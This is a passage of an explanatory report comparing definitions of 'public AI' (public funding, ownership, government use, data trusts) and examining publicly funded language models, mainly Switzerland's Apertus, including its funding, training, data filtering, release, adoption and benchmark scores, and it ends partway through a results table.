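# What "public AI" could mean: publicly funded models, public ownership, government use and data trusts compared

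## What do people mean by "public AI"?

"Public AI" is a disputed term for artificial intelligence in which the public is more than a customer. Depending on who uses it, the term can cover taxpayer-funded AI models, state-owned computers or company shares, government offices' use of AI, and data held on the public's behalf. Most of the debate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and produce text in response to requests.

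The Public AI Network (2024), a group of researchers and policy specialists from universities, think tanks and non-profit organisations, credits the phrase "public AI" to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who published the essay "Build AI by the People, for the People" in 2023. The network built a white paper around the term and hoped that the word "public" could stay "vague but exciting", a phrase that goes back to the first proposal for the World Wide Web. Vagueness is more useful for building a coalition than for comparing proposals. A minister who promises public AI might mean a national supercomputer or a chatbot subscription for civil servants, which would give citizens very different things.

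Most proposals start from a worry that a few companies dominate AI. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper commissioned by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, points out that Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. It cites an estimate that these three cloud companies supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and much of what such companies raise goes back to the three as payment for computing. The white paper describes these conditions as features of a natural monopoly, a market that tends towards one or a few suppliers because larger companies have lower costs. That description fits chips and data centres better than models, since companies in China, the United States and France release competing models that anyone can download.

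### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is a stack of layers, and a different organisation can own each one. The bottom layer is compute, which includes specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the software that lets thousands of chips work together, and time on all of these. The next layer is data. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text (pretraining), then on smaller sets of worked examples and human judgements of good and bad answers (post-training). Training produces the model, which consists of an architecture (the plan of the calculation) and parameters (the numbers that training has adjusted, often many billions of them).

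A trained model is a file that does nothing until somebody runs it. Running it to answer requests is called inference, which also needs chips, for every request, as long as the service lasts. The top layer is the application, such as a chat window or a tool that sorts benefit claims, through which people use the model. Sieker and colleagues count inference as part of the application layer, but separating the two is useful because much of the argument about public AI is about who pays for inference.

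An AI system can be public at some layers and private at others. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes the parameters, code and training data of its OLMo models, but it trained OLMo on Google's machines and offers it through Google's cloud. Spain's ALIA is public at more layers, since a public research centre trained it on a public supercomputer. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes how the Swiss model Apertus reaches the public mainly through a non-profit, the Public AI Inference Utility, which runs it on computing power donated from several countries. Public resources can also serve private ends. The European Union's AI Factories are supercomputers funded with public and private money, and a start-up may use one to build a closed product unless the access rules forbid it. Common Voice,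 an open collection of recorded speech from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, is as useful to a large company as to a university.

In 2024, the Public AI Network sorted existing projects by layer. It listed examples of public compute (a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in the United States) and public models (SEA-LION, for South-East Asian languages). It entered "none, yet" for expert datasets, application marketplaces, and complete public services comparable to ChatGPT.

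### Open models and public goods

Developers differ in how much of a model they release. Anyone can download the parameters ("weights") of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and adapt it by further training. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation, all under open licences. Tan and colleagues argue that researchers who have only the parameters can observe what a model does, but cannot trace a behaviour to the data behind it or verify a company's account of the training. Open-weight models can also carry restrictive licence terms. Meta's terms for its Llama models, for example, included a right to revoke the licence.

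There is no agreed threshold for calling an AI system "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a pass-or-fail definition for AI in October 2024. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and they must receive the parameters, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers can sometimes meet this test without releasing the data itself, so a system may pass without being fully open in the sense above. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report for the Asian Development Bank, found that the experts consulted treated openness as a spectrum that varies by component, though its survey had only 37 respondents. Both approaches are useful, since a funder can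 write a pass-or-fail test into a contract and a user can see from a graded description which components are missing.

A file that anyone may copy looks like what economists call a public good, an idea that goes back to Paul Samuelson's work of 1954. A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use doesn't leave less for others, and non-excludable, meaning it is impossible or prohibitively expensive to keep people out. Both properties come in degrees. Street lighting is a stock example of a public good. Food is a private good because it is both rival and excludable. A streaming service is non-rival but excludable, which makes it a club good. Fish stocks are common-pool resources because they are rival but hard to fence off.

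Published parameters are close to a pure public good. A million people can copy the file without using it up, and once copies sit on servers around the world, the publisher can hardly recall them, whatever the licence terms. Inference is further from one, because each person's requests take up chip capacity that someone else could have used, and the chip's owner can turn away anyone who does not pay. Suppose that training a model costs *F* once and that answering a request costs *c*, which would be zero for a pure public good. Serving *n* requests then costs *F* + *cn*. Publishing the parameters spares everyone else the *F*, but someone still has to pay the *cn*, which grows with use.

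Tan and colleagues therefore call the most advanced models impure public goods, meaning that people can share them freely but need private complements, such as chips and energy, to use them. They compare the models to a library whose books are free to read but whose catalogue has grown so large that ordinary readers can't find anything without hiring a guide. The books are still public goods, but only people who can afford a guide get the knowledge in them. They also compare the models to lighthouses, which shipowners finance through compulsory dues, and add that much depends on who ends up collecting the dues for AI.

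How widely the argument applies depends on the size of *c*. Small open models run on an ordinary computer, as Tan and colleagues concede, and their users barely notice the cost. For the largest models, inference is an ongoing expense that few volunteers can afford. Sceptics answer that commercial hosts already run open models for low fees, so public provision would duplicate a working market. Tan and colleagues reply that companies can withdraw such offers, as Alibaba did when it decided in April 2026 to end free access to its Qwen Code tool. The example only partly supports their point, because under a permissive licence other hosts can still run the parameters a company has already released. Users do lose the free service, and they have no claim on the next version.

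A better reason for public inference may be that whoever runs a model collects a record of what people ask and which answers they reject, as the paper also observes. Developers need that record to improve a model, and the company that collects it seldom shares it.

Writers on public AI also use "public good" more loosely, to mean anything that serves the common good. The Public AI Network, for example, says people once saw Twitter and Reddit as public goods. An economist would have called them club goods even then, because both companies could always shut users out.

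### Four meanings and three tests

The most familiar meaning of public AI is public funding, where a government pays for a model, a dataset or the research behind them. Funding alone doesn't determine who may use the result, so the conditions attached to it matter a great deal.

Public ownership can mean two quite different things. A state can own computers and decide who gets time on them, or it can invest in AI companies, as US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, and get whatever dividends and votes its shares carry. Government use means that a tax office or a hospital, for example, buys, hosts or builds an AI system for its own work. Citizens may be subject to the system's results without having chosen to use it. "Public AI" can also refer to data trusts, in which a public body or independent trustees hold material such as medical records or recordings of a minority language, under a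 duty to the people it comes from. The Public AI Network presents these trusts as a fairer replacement for a system in which companies take what they find online.

These arrangements can be compared on three criteria: access (who may use a system and at what price), control (who can change or stop it), and accountability (who must explain its failures and put them right). These do not always go together. Anyone can download Llama, but nobody outside Meta has a say in its next version. A ministry that rents a chatbot can switch it off but relies on the supplier to change the underlying model. A parliament can summon a minister whose chatbot gave wrong advice, but it has no similar power over volunteers whose free model someone else built into a product.

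Much of the literature does not separate accountability from control. In the Public AI Network's definition, for instance, "public accountability" includes the public's ultimate control over development. The two should be considered separately, because an agency may be accountable for a system it cannot change.

### How the definitions differ

The leading definitions of public AI differ most on ownership. The strongest demand for public ownership comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator at Vanderbilt University in the United States. According to Sieker and colleagues' summary of its 2024 paper on public AI and national security, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal want the public to fund, own and operate an AI stack, including data centres and cloud services. This would be a public option, a government service that competes with private ones rather than replacing them. They would combine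 it with utility-style regulation that stops one firm from controlling several layers of the stack, requires firms to treat customers alike, and limits foreign ownership. They also expect governments that can build for themselves to get better prices from contractors.

The Public AI Network defines public AI by three features and does not require state ownership. Public access means that everyone can use essential AI capabilities free or at cost. Public accountability means that the public takes part in development and has the final say. Permanent public goods means funding and upkeep that prevent the results from later passing into private hands. State ownership is one way to secure that permanence, but the network suggests others, such as philanthropic money with safeguards, usage fees, or a company in which a representative assembly makes the decisions instead of the shareholders. The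 network insists on all three features together because it expects private providers to use the label "public AI" while remaining gatekeepers.

The Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI*, also from 2024, is warier of the state. It describes an ecosystem of projects that promote public goods, public orientation and public use. Public goods are shared, open resources at every layer of the stack. Public orientation means attention to people whom the market serves badly, and public use means applications that companies neglect, such as detecting illegal mining. The foundation argues that neither large companies nor governments should be able to settle AI's future alone, and it counts overdependence on government money among the dangers. Sieker and colleagues object that the paper offers no concrete way to end dependence on commercial chips and cloud services. The objection is fair, although a state-owned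 data centre usually buys its chips from the same suppliers. A text published by the AI Now Institute gives Mozilla's terms as public goods, public participation and public benefit, which makes participation a separate requirement.

Sieker and colleagues accommodate most of these views by treating publicness as a matter of degree. They judge a system by its public attributes (whether it is accessible, open and interoperable), its public functions (whether it serves public goals) and public control (whether the public governs, funds or produces it). They place projects on a "gradient of publicness" with six levels.

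| Level | Example | Attributes | Functions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commercial components with public attributes | PyTorch, model-building software that Meta released | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2. Commercial infrastructure with public attributes and functions | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3. Public computing infrastructure | EU AI Factories | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
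| 4. Public provision of components | Common Voice | High | Moderate to high | High |
| 5. Full public stack on commercial compute | OLMo | High | Moderate to high | Low for compute |
| 6. Full public stack | ALIA | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The gradient is useful for showing what a project lacks, but it is less reliable as a ranking. Control drops between levels 4 and 5 because those levels are ordered by how complete the stack is. Common Voice gets a high mark for public control even though a private foundation runs it. The white paper also calls public control the minimum condition for digital infrastructure to count as public, yet it includes weak cases that have public attributes and some public functions but little public control. One way to reconcile the two statements is to read the lower levels as steps towards public AI. *Public AI*, a shorter version of the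 argument on the OECD's AI policy site, fits this reading because it recommends making systems more public without insisting that they be fully public.

For Tan and colleagues the weight falls on running models, as one would expect from their account of impure public goods. They set out four principles:

- Public support: money and infrastructure for inference, deployment, post-training and data, as well as for pretraining.
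- Public access: everyone, including researchers without resources and local communities, can build, adapt and use competitive models.
- Public accountability: institutions that answer to the public, among them universities and non-profits, host and maintain the models.
- Private commitments: governments encourage or oblige companies to make promises on openness, safety and community control.

Access here means more than free use of a chatbot, because it includes the ability to change the model. The last principle is absent from the Public AI Network's definition and brings the paper closer to Vanderbilt's mix of provision and regulation.

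Stinckwich and colleagues approach public AI through certification. The UN-backed Digital Public Goods Alliance keeps a registry of open software, data, content and AI systems that help to reach the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Its standard has nine indicators: relevance to those goals, an approved open licence, clear ownership, independence from closed platforms, documentation, a way to extract non-personal data, compliance with privacy and other laws, adherence to open standards and good practice, and a design that avoids harm. Stinckwich and colleagues' working definition of an AI digital public good is an AI system, meaning models, data, code, documentation and interfaces together, that meets the standard's requirements on licensing, law and good practice, harm and development goals. The standard requires clear ownership but not public ownership, so a company's model could qualify.

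The registry held 241 entries at the beginning of 2026, but Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, writes in the report's foreword that no AI system has yet won formal recognition. The few submissions under review had run into difficulties over how open the training data must be and what evidence could show that a system will do no harm. Such evidence is especially hard to provide for a general-purpose model, because most of the harm arises later, in uses that its developer may never see.

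In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, a November 2026 essay, Cominassi and Bani ask who pays for AI, who controls it and, above all, who decides what it is for. They consider public money only a start, because a taxpayer-funded model can still be closed to audit and follow its builder's plans. They also deny that a government makes AI public by buying it or hosting it domestically. Tests of openness don't settle the question of purpose, because a developer can publish everything, submit to oversight and still spend the money on something citizens would not have chosen. Cominassi and Bani propose putting the question to voters, beginning with the 2027 French and Italian elections. Elections would settle it only roughly, because voters choose among whole programmes, and someone would still have to turn a mandate into choices about languages, data and uses.

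The definitions agree on openness, a public purpose and some public say, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the same people contributed to them. Joshua Tan worked on the Public AI Network's white paper before leading the ICML paper. The network thanks Sitaraman, Tarkowski and two of Mozilla's authors, and Cominassi reviewed the Bertelsmann paper. All of them also favour public AI. A critic might have defined it by its cost to taxpayers or the power it gives officials.

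### Sovereign AI and open-source AI

Sovereign AI is capacity that a state can keep running without depending on foreign suppliers, regardless of who owns it or what it is for. A private company's military system on domestic chips could be fully sovereign and offer the public no access. OLMo scores high on the gradient of publicness, but a European government that relied on Google's cloud to run it would gain little independence. Most countries cannot achieve full sovereignty. The policy analyst Pablo Chavez, whom Sieker and colleagues quote, compares what they are building to a Jenga tower, where they have enough control and knowledge to react to events but not complete control.

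Cominassi and Bani argue that sovereignty has limits as a goal, using the example of the European Union's Tech Sovereignty Package of June 2026, which covers chips, cloud computing and open-source software. They say such measures secure Europe's capacity but do not settle what it will be used for. The OECD site's *Public AI* goes further and urges governments to stop competing nationally for chips and work together on open models instead. Sovereignty still matters, because no public body can promise lasting access to a system that a foreign company or government can switch off. Tan and colleagues themselves recommend public AI to governments as part of digital sovereignty, and Sieker and colleagues accept that any public AI programme has to decide how much control over the stack it needs.

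Open-source AI also differs from public AI, because openness concerns the terms on which people may inspect, use and change the parts of a system, not who pays for inference or who decides on the next version. The Public AI Network complains that the term "open source" leaves critical parts of the development process unspecified, so large firms can adopt it while keeping their market power. It also notes that public developers without the computers to offer a service can make their model available only by publishing it, and that commercial hosts then earn money from it while the developers keep looking for grants.

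Maximum openness is not always in the public's interest, either. Stinckwich and colleagues consider managed access for components too sensitive to publish, and patient records are an obvious case. A health service could run a model on such data under strict public control, and the system would be public in most respects but only partly open.

### How the definitions apply to three cases

Three invented cases show how the definitions differ. In the first, a government pays a university to train a fully open model on a public supercomputer, but nobody funds a service to run it. In the second, a ministry buys a chatbot from a company that keeps the model closed, and offers it to citizens for free. In the third, a state buys a tenth of an AI company's shares, with ordinary voting rights, and pays the dividends into a public fund. The verdicts below apply each definition's criteria to these cases,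 and the people who wrote the definitions might dispute some of them.

| Definition | Taxpayer-funded open model | Government chatbot from a company | State shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI Network | Partly: a public good, but most people cannot run it | No: free access, private control | No: no access to any system |
| Mozilla Foundation | Yes, if it serves neglected needs | Partly: public use, no shared resource | No |
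| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | Partly: public model and compute, no service | No: a private firm owns the system | No: the state does not operate the company |
| Sieker and colleagues | Yes: close to level 6 | Barely: a public function, little openness or control | No: a few votes, no public attributes |
| Tan and colleagues | Partly: support ends before inference | No: nobody outside the company can adapt it | No, unless the state extracts commitments |
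| Stinckwich and colleagues | Eligible, if it passes on harm, law and development goals | No: no open licence | Does not apply |
| Cominassi and Bani | Public money; control and purpose depend on the contract | Public money; the vendor controls the model | Public money; the company's board sets the purpose |

Only the open model comes close to passing, and a public inference service would remove the most common objection to it. The chatbot does badly, even though it is the only one of the three that most citizens could use tomorrow. Few people have the means to run the open model. Definitions that put openness and control first therefore favour a model that fewer people can use, and a ministry with a backlog of unanswered letters might reasonably choose the chatbot instead.

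The shareholding meets almost none of the definitions because they concern AI systems, and a share is a claim on a company. It could still bring in money for the public, a benefit that access, control and accountability do not measure. The control it gives depends on the size of the stake, the votes attached to each share and how the other shares are distributed.

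## How are publicly funded models built, and what has come of them?

Public money has paid for large language models since at least 2022, when a collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM. Hugging Face led the work, and about a thousand researchers took part. They wanted an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, which outsiders could use only through the company's service. French research agencies gave them time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, and BigScience valued the grant at about €3 million. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

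Tan and colleagues credit BLOOM and similar projects that used public computers with prompting a wave of open models and datasets, including FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text. BLOOM became outdated quickly. Its organisers had planned BigScience as a one-year workshop, so no permanent team was responsible for a second version. Switzerland's Apertus has more stable institutional backing, and its developers have documented it in unusual detail.

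### Who paid for Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, develop Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. Their joint programme started in December 2023 with more than 10 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip working for one hour) on the centre's Alps supercomputer, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*. The ETH Board, which supervises the federal institutes, then set aside CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Industry partners also contribute, above all Swisscom, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss state.

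The chip-hours and the grant also support other research, including models for particular fields, so neither total is the cost of Apertus alone. At an assumed two francs per chip-hour, the computing time would be worth another CHF 20 million, as much as the grant. Switzerland could provide that time directly because it already had Alps. A government without such a machine would have to build one or rent chips from the companies it hopes to depend on less. In *Compliant by design*, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) adds that Switzerland was fortunate to have bought its chips before the United States restricted their export.

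### The training run

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of one. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger one used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once and took about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. The team estimates that repeating it would take 90 days on all 4,096 chips, including overheads, or nearly 9 million chip-hours and about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. SATW puts the electricity bill for training above CHF 1 million.

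Much of the work involved fixing faults. Engineers at CSCS traced erratic speeds to slow storage and a fault in Nvidia's driver software, and patched a flaw in the Linux operating system that had been crashing machines. The team also tried a less precise number format that made training 26% faster, but went back to the old format when the model's prediction error jumped after about 300 billion tokens. A public body that wants its own model therefore needs both a grant of computer time and engineers who can find such faults.

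The order of the training text also mattered. Training began with general web pages and basic mathematics and code. Later stages used more carefully selected web text and a larger share of mathematics and code, and the final stage added worked examples of tasks.

### How the team filtered the data

About 40% of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English. The corpus contained 1,811 languages, but many of them contributed very little text, so the count is a poor guide to what Apertus can do. Post-training covered 149 languages.

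Apertus differs most from other models in how its developers treated website owners who object to AI training. A site can publish a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they crawl, so text collected in 2015 stays in a dataset even if the owner objected in 2024. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the objections retroactively. They took the million English-language domains that supplied the most text, and the top million in other languages, and fetched their robots.txt files from January 2025. If a file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted the blocked text from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

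The method assumes that a site consents if it has not objected. Sites with no robots.txt file stayed in, as did smaller sites outside the two lists. An objection covers only the site where it appears, so it did not protect a novelist whose book somebody had copied onto another website.

The team treated personal data less strictly. Its software searched for email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and international bank account numbers, and replaced them with neutral markers. This filter leaves names, street addresses and medical histories in place because they have no fixed format that a program can recognise. The team also didn't use it on mathematics and code, where it raised too many false alarms. To remove toxic text, the team trained classifiers in nine languages and discarded the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each.

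As a further safeguard, the training program ignored about 2% of the tokens when scoring the model's predictions, so the model was never trained to predict every word of a passage in sequence. To test this, the researchers planted extracts from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some as many as 128 times, and found that the technique strongly suppressed word-for-word recall. This makes Apertus less likely to reproduce a protected text, but it does not settle whether training on that text was lawful.

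### What they released

The first version of Apertus came out in September 2025. The team published the parameters, copies of the model saved during training, the training code, the tests, and scripts that rebuild the training data from public sources. The software and models are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell them. Apertus is a fully open model by the definitions in the previous section.

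Apertus is openly released, but the summary of its training data is incomplete. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish such a summary, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades them. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the newest version's summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The summary got full marks for its account of public datasets but almost none for crawled data, because the developers disclosed that they used crawlers and gave no details. The grade covers only the summary, and a programmer can look up the datasets in the wider release. A photographer or publisher who wants to know whether a crawler took their work is more likely to start with the summary.

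CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, and the technical report followed in October. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that they continued training the existing models, the smaller on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger on another 2 trillion. Both models now accept images and sound as well as text, but answer only in text. They can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, and they follow instructions and use external software tools more reliably. An optional thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, raised the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. Tool use does not work in this mode, according to the model's documentation, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*. The team has also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models for weaker hardware.

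Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, and Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is not meant to compete with the most advanced commercial models. Apertus 2 had not appeared by late November 2026. In July, the non-profit behind the Public AI Inference Utility told readers to expect it in "months, not years" (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026), and the official roadmap schedules it for 2027.

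### Who uses Apertus

Apertus had passed four million downloads a year after its launch, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. That is an average of roughly 330,000 a month. Tan and colleagues give monthly download figures from January 2026 of 6 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and 170,000 for OLMo 3-7B. The comparison is rough, since the Apertus figure appears to cover the whole family, but it suggests that Apertus is popular for a fully open model, though downloaded far less than a well-known open-weight one. Downloads are also a weak measure of use, because an automated test can fetch the same file many times and a single copy can serve thousands of people.

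Oleg Lavrovsky, who runs the project's community work, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative versions. The most substantial public-sector case is the canton of Ticino, which is moving the automatic translation of its administrative documents to Apertus. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how a local company, Artificialy, adapted the smaller model for the canton and trained it further in languages such as Romanian and Ukrainian. The migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and can now translate them without sending them to a commercial provider. The Basel news site Bajour runs Apertus on its own machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Researchers at EPFL have used Apertus as one of the bases for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical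 models.

The Zurich digital agency Liip has been more cautious. It runs ZüriCityGPT, which answers residents' questions about the city. In *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*, Liip says the main service uses an OpenAI model, while Apertus powers a parallel open-source version. The agency's head of generative AI, Josef Kruckenberg, told Swissinfo that Liip had not yet used Apertus in client projects. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than its predecessor, but it still fell short on faithfulness, meaning that the sources supplied to the model support every part of its answer. One wrong answer, about Zurich's population, arose partly because the search software had picked an outdated source. Liip does use Apertus 1.5 for some internal work, such as drafting project tickets.

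These cases suggest that Apertus does best where documents are confidential or where the languages it supports are an advantage. Customers with neither need have less reason to choose it. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy says his company uses Apertus because it is a good model, not out of charity, though Artificialy also earns money from adapting it.

The largest potential audience came in September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its chat assistant, Lumo. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, writes that this makes the model an option for tens of millions of users, though fewer may actually use it. The feedback may be more valuable than the larger audience, because the research team had never before received such data from everyday use. Users can choose to send anonymised comments on an answer, which Proton passes to the team.

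### Projects in Spain, the EU and Singapore

Other publicly funded projects have made different choices about scale and about whether to train a model from scratch.

| Project | Led by | Money | Computing | Languages | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience | Computing grant worth about €3 million | Jean Zay, France | 46 | 176 billion parameters, 2022 |
| Apertus | ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS | CHF 20 million for the wider initiative, plus partners | Over 10 million chip-hours on Alps, also for the wider initiative | 1,811 in the training data | 8 and 70 billion, 2025 and 2026 |
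| ALIA | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Spanish government and EU recovery funds | MareNostrum 5, Spain | Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque, Galician and other European languages | Up to 40 billion, from 2025 |
| EuroLLM | European universities and companies | EU research and computing grants | MareNostrum 5 | 35 | 9 billion in 2024, later 22 billion |
| OpenEuroLLM | Consortium of 20 European institutions | €37.4 million | Over 10 million chip-hours on four EU systems | Official EU languages and some others | Small reference models so far |
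| SEA-LION | AI Singapore | Part of a S$70 million national programme | Mostly further training of existing models | Southeast Asian languages | Several versions since 2023 |

Spain's ALIA is the project most like Apertus, since a national supercomputing centre leads it and it emphasises languages that companies neglect. When Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez presented it in January 2025, the government named two pilot uses: a chatbot for the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors diagnose heart failure. Cominassi and Bani treat ALIA as proof that public investment can produce open models. It is weaker evidence that people will use them, because a pilot can end without becoming a service.

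EuroLLM's best-documented user is another public project, Apertus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues included a set of multilingual worked examples from the EuroLLM team in Apertus's training data. Counting only the people who chat with a public model misses this kind of benefit, which depends on developers publishing their data as well as their parameters.

OpenEuroLLM has the largest announced budget of the European projects, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe programme, but it has achieved less so far. Tan and colleagues call the quality of its models "still unremarkable" by the standards of leading open-weight families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Their judgement has some credibility because one of the paper's contributors receives OpenEuroLLM funding. The consortium had only recently obtained most of its computing time when they wrote the paper, so its main models may be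 better.

AI Singapore trained its first small SEA-LION models from scratch, then switched to the cheaper approach of adapting other developers' models with further training on Southeast Asian text. One version builds on Google's Gemma and another on Apertus. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat used SEA-LION for their Sahabat-AI models. Adaptation lets a small team benefit each time someone else releases a better model, but the team is bound by the original's licence terms and may not know what data it was trained on. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that the organisation chose Apertus for one version because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what went into a model. He also said that true openness rules out some data, which reduces performance.

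### Many projects sharing limited compute

European governments have often paid for one model per language. Tan and colleagues list CroissantLLM for French, GPT-SW3 for Swedish and neighbouring languages, Minerva for Italian, NorMistral for Norwegian, and FinGPT and Poro for Finnish. Most relied on computing time granted by the EU's supercomputing programme or national centres. The models worked well enough in their languages to be useful, but the grants were divided among so many projects that none had enough computing time to train a model near the frontier.

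Splitting a fixed amount of compute among several projects limits what each can train. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as *C* ≈ 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For the larger Apertus model this gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, close to the 6.7 × 10²⁴ that its developers calculated. If ten projects shared that compute equally and kept the same ratio of tokens to parameters, *N* and *D* would each shrink by a factor of the square root of ten. Each project could then train a model of about 22 billion parameters on 4.7 trillion tokens, and the ten models could not be combined to recreate the large one.

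The obvious remedy is to pool resources, as OpenEuroLLM does. Its computing allocation is roughly what Switzerland alone gave its initiative at the start, though a chip-hour on an older machine provides less computation than one on Alps. The time is also split across four supercomputers in different countries, which makes one very large training run harder to organise. Pooling has not ended the duplication either. Tan and colleagues describe a shift from single-language models to broadly multilingual ones, but the projects they name include OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM, Spain's Salamandra, Germany's Teuken and Latvia's TildeOpen, which cover many of the same languages.

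There is a case for small projects. Sweden built GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT was poor at Scandinavian languages at the time, and a country that trains its own model also trains its own engineers. Concentrating resources on one large project also has drawbacks. In Switzerland, research groups compete for time on the Alps supercomputer, and the last completed round distributed 8.5 million chip-hours, according to the EPFL AI Center. Apertus takes a significant share of the public computing available, which leaves less for other projects that might include medical or climate models. Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about the allocation.

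### Paying for upkeep

After a model is trained, somebody has to run it for users, update its knowledge, answer complaints and keep it working with other people's software. Unlike a training run, this work has no fixed start or end date and produces no result that a minister can announce. When Apertus 1.5 came out, for example, two standard programs for running models did not yet support it, so it needed modified versions of them. Few users will install special software when a commercial model works straight away.

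Updates cost much less than the original training. The larger Apertus model processed 723 tokens per second on each chip in its first run. At that speed, the 2 trillion tokens added in version 1.5 would take about 770,000 chip-hours, roughly an eighth of what the first 15 trillion required. This excludes salaries and further training on worked examples. The timing of the cost is a bigger problem than the amount, because updates must be funded every year and research grants expire. The ETH Board's funding of CHF 20 million runs to 2028.

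The Swiss AI Initiative promises new parameters at least twice a year and advises users to replace their copies every six months, but nearly eleven months passed between versions 1.0 and 1.5. To keep its promise, the team would have to publish another release by late January 2027.

Running the model for the public is a separate expense. Outside Switzerland, the donors behind the Public AI Inference Utility, which also helps to host ALIA and EuroLLM, cover most of it. CSCS started its own service with version 1.5, but only for its users and the Swiss academic community. The initiative's public funders paid for the model, but most taxpayers who use it do so through a charity or a company.

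### Access, control and accountability

The Apache licence is irrevocable, so a future Swiss government could stop funding Apertus but could not take back the copies people already have. BLOOM's licence was narrower because it prohibited a list of uses. Apertus 1.5 has a milder restriction, which is that users must accept an acceptable-use policy and share their email address before downloading it from Hugging Face. No licence supplies a machine to run the model on or guarantees a next version, but Liip notes that the inference utility offers the smaller model in a chat window without a login and the larger one with a free account.

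A small group controls the next version of Apertus. Schlag and two EPFL professors, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, lead the project. The ETH Board and CSCS control much of the money and computing time, and the Swiss government appoints most of the board. Users can comment on the model, and the team publishes the Apertus Charter, which sets out the principles it trains the model to follow, but neither users nor voters have a formal say in the next version. Anyone who wants a different version may build one, as AI Singapore did, though this freedom is most useful to organisations with their own chips and engineers.

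Accountability is the weakest of the three. A person who finds private information in the training data can write to the dataset's owner or to the Apertus team, whose documentation gives an address for such requests. The model has no output filter that could block the information at once, so the team changes its data filters, and the change takes effect with the next release. But version 1.5 started from the parameters of version 1.0, so deleting a document from later training data may not remove what the model has already learned from it. Only retraining from scratch would do so with certainty, and that would take millions of chip-hours. Old copies also stay in circulation, so the team collects email addresses partly to tell the organisations that run Apertus to update.

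Someone affected by a model's mistake has to turn to whoever deployed the model. A person in Ticino with a mistranslated residence document would complain to the canton, and a Lumo user would complain to Proton. The Apache licence disclaims any warranty, so neither the canton nor Proton could use it to recover the cost of the error from ETH Zurich or EPFL.

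## Can a public model keep up with commercial ones, and does it need to?

Publicly funded models trail the best commercial ones by a wide margin, though independent measurements are scarce. Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析*, a page from a company that ranks AI models on a common index, gives no score for the 2025 version of the larger Apertus model and lists no public service for testing it. The most detailed comparison comes from the Apertus team. Xu and colleagues ran Apertus 1.5 and its rivals on the same tests, with thinking mode off for all of them. Developers choose which tests to publish, but they have little reason to make their own model look worse than it is.

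| Test (scores in per cent) | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | EuroLLM 22B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| The same in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 65.0 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
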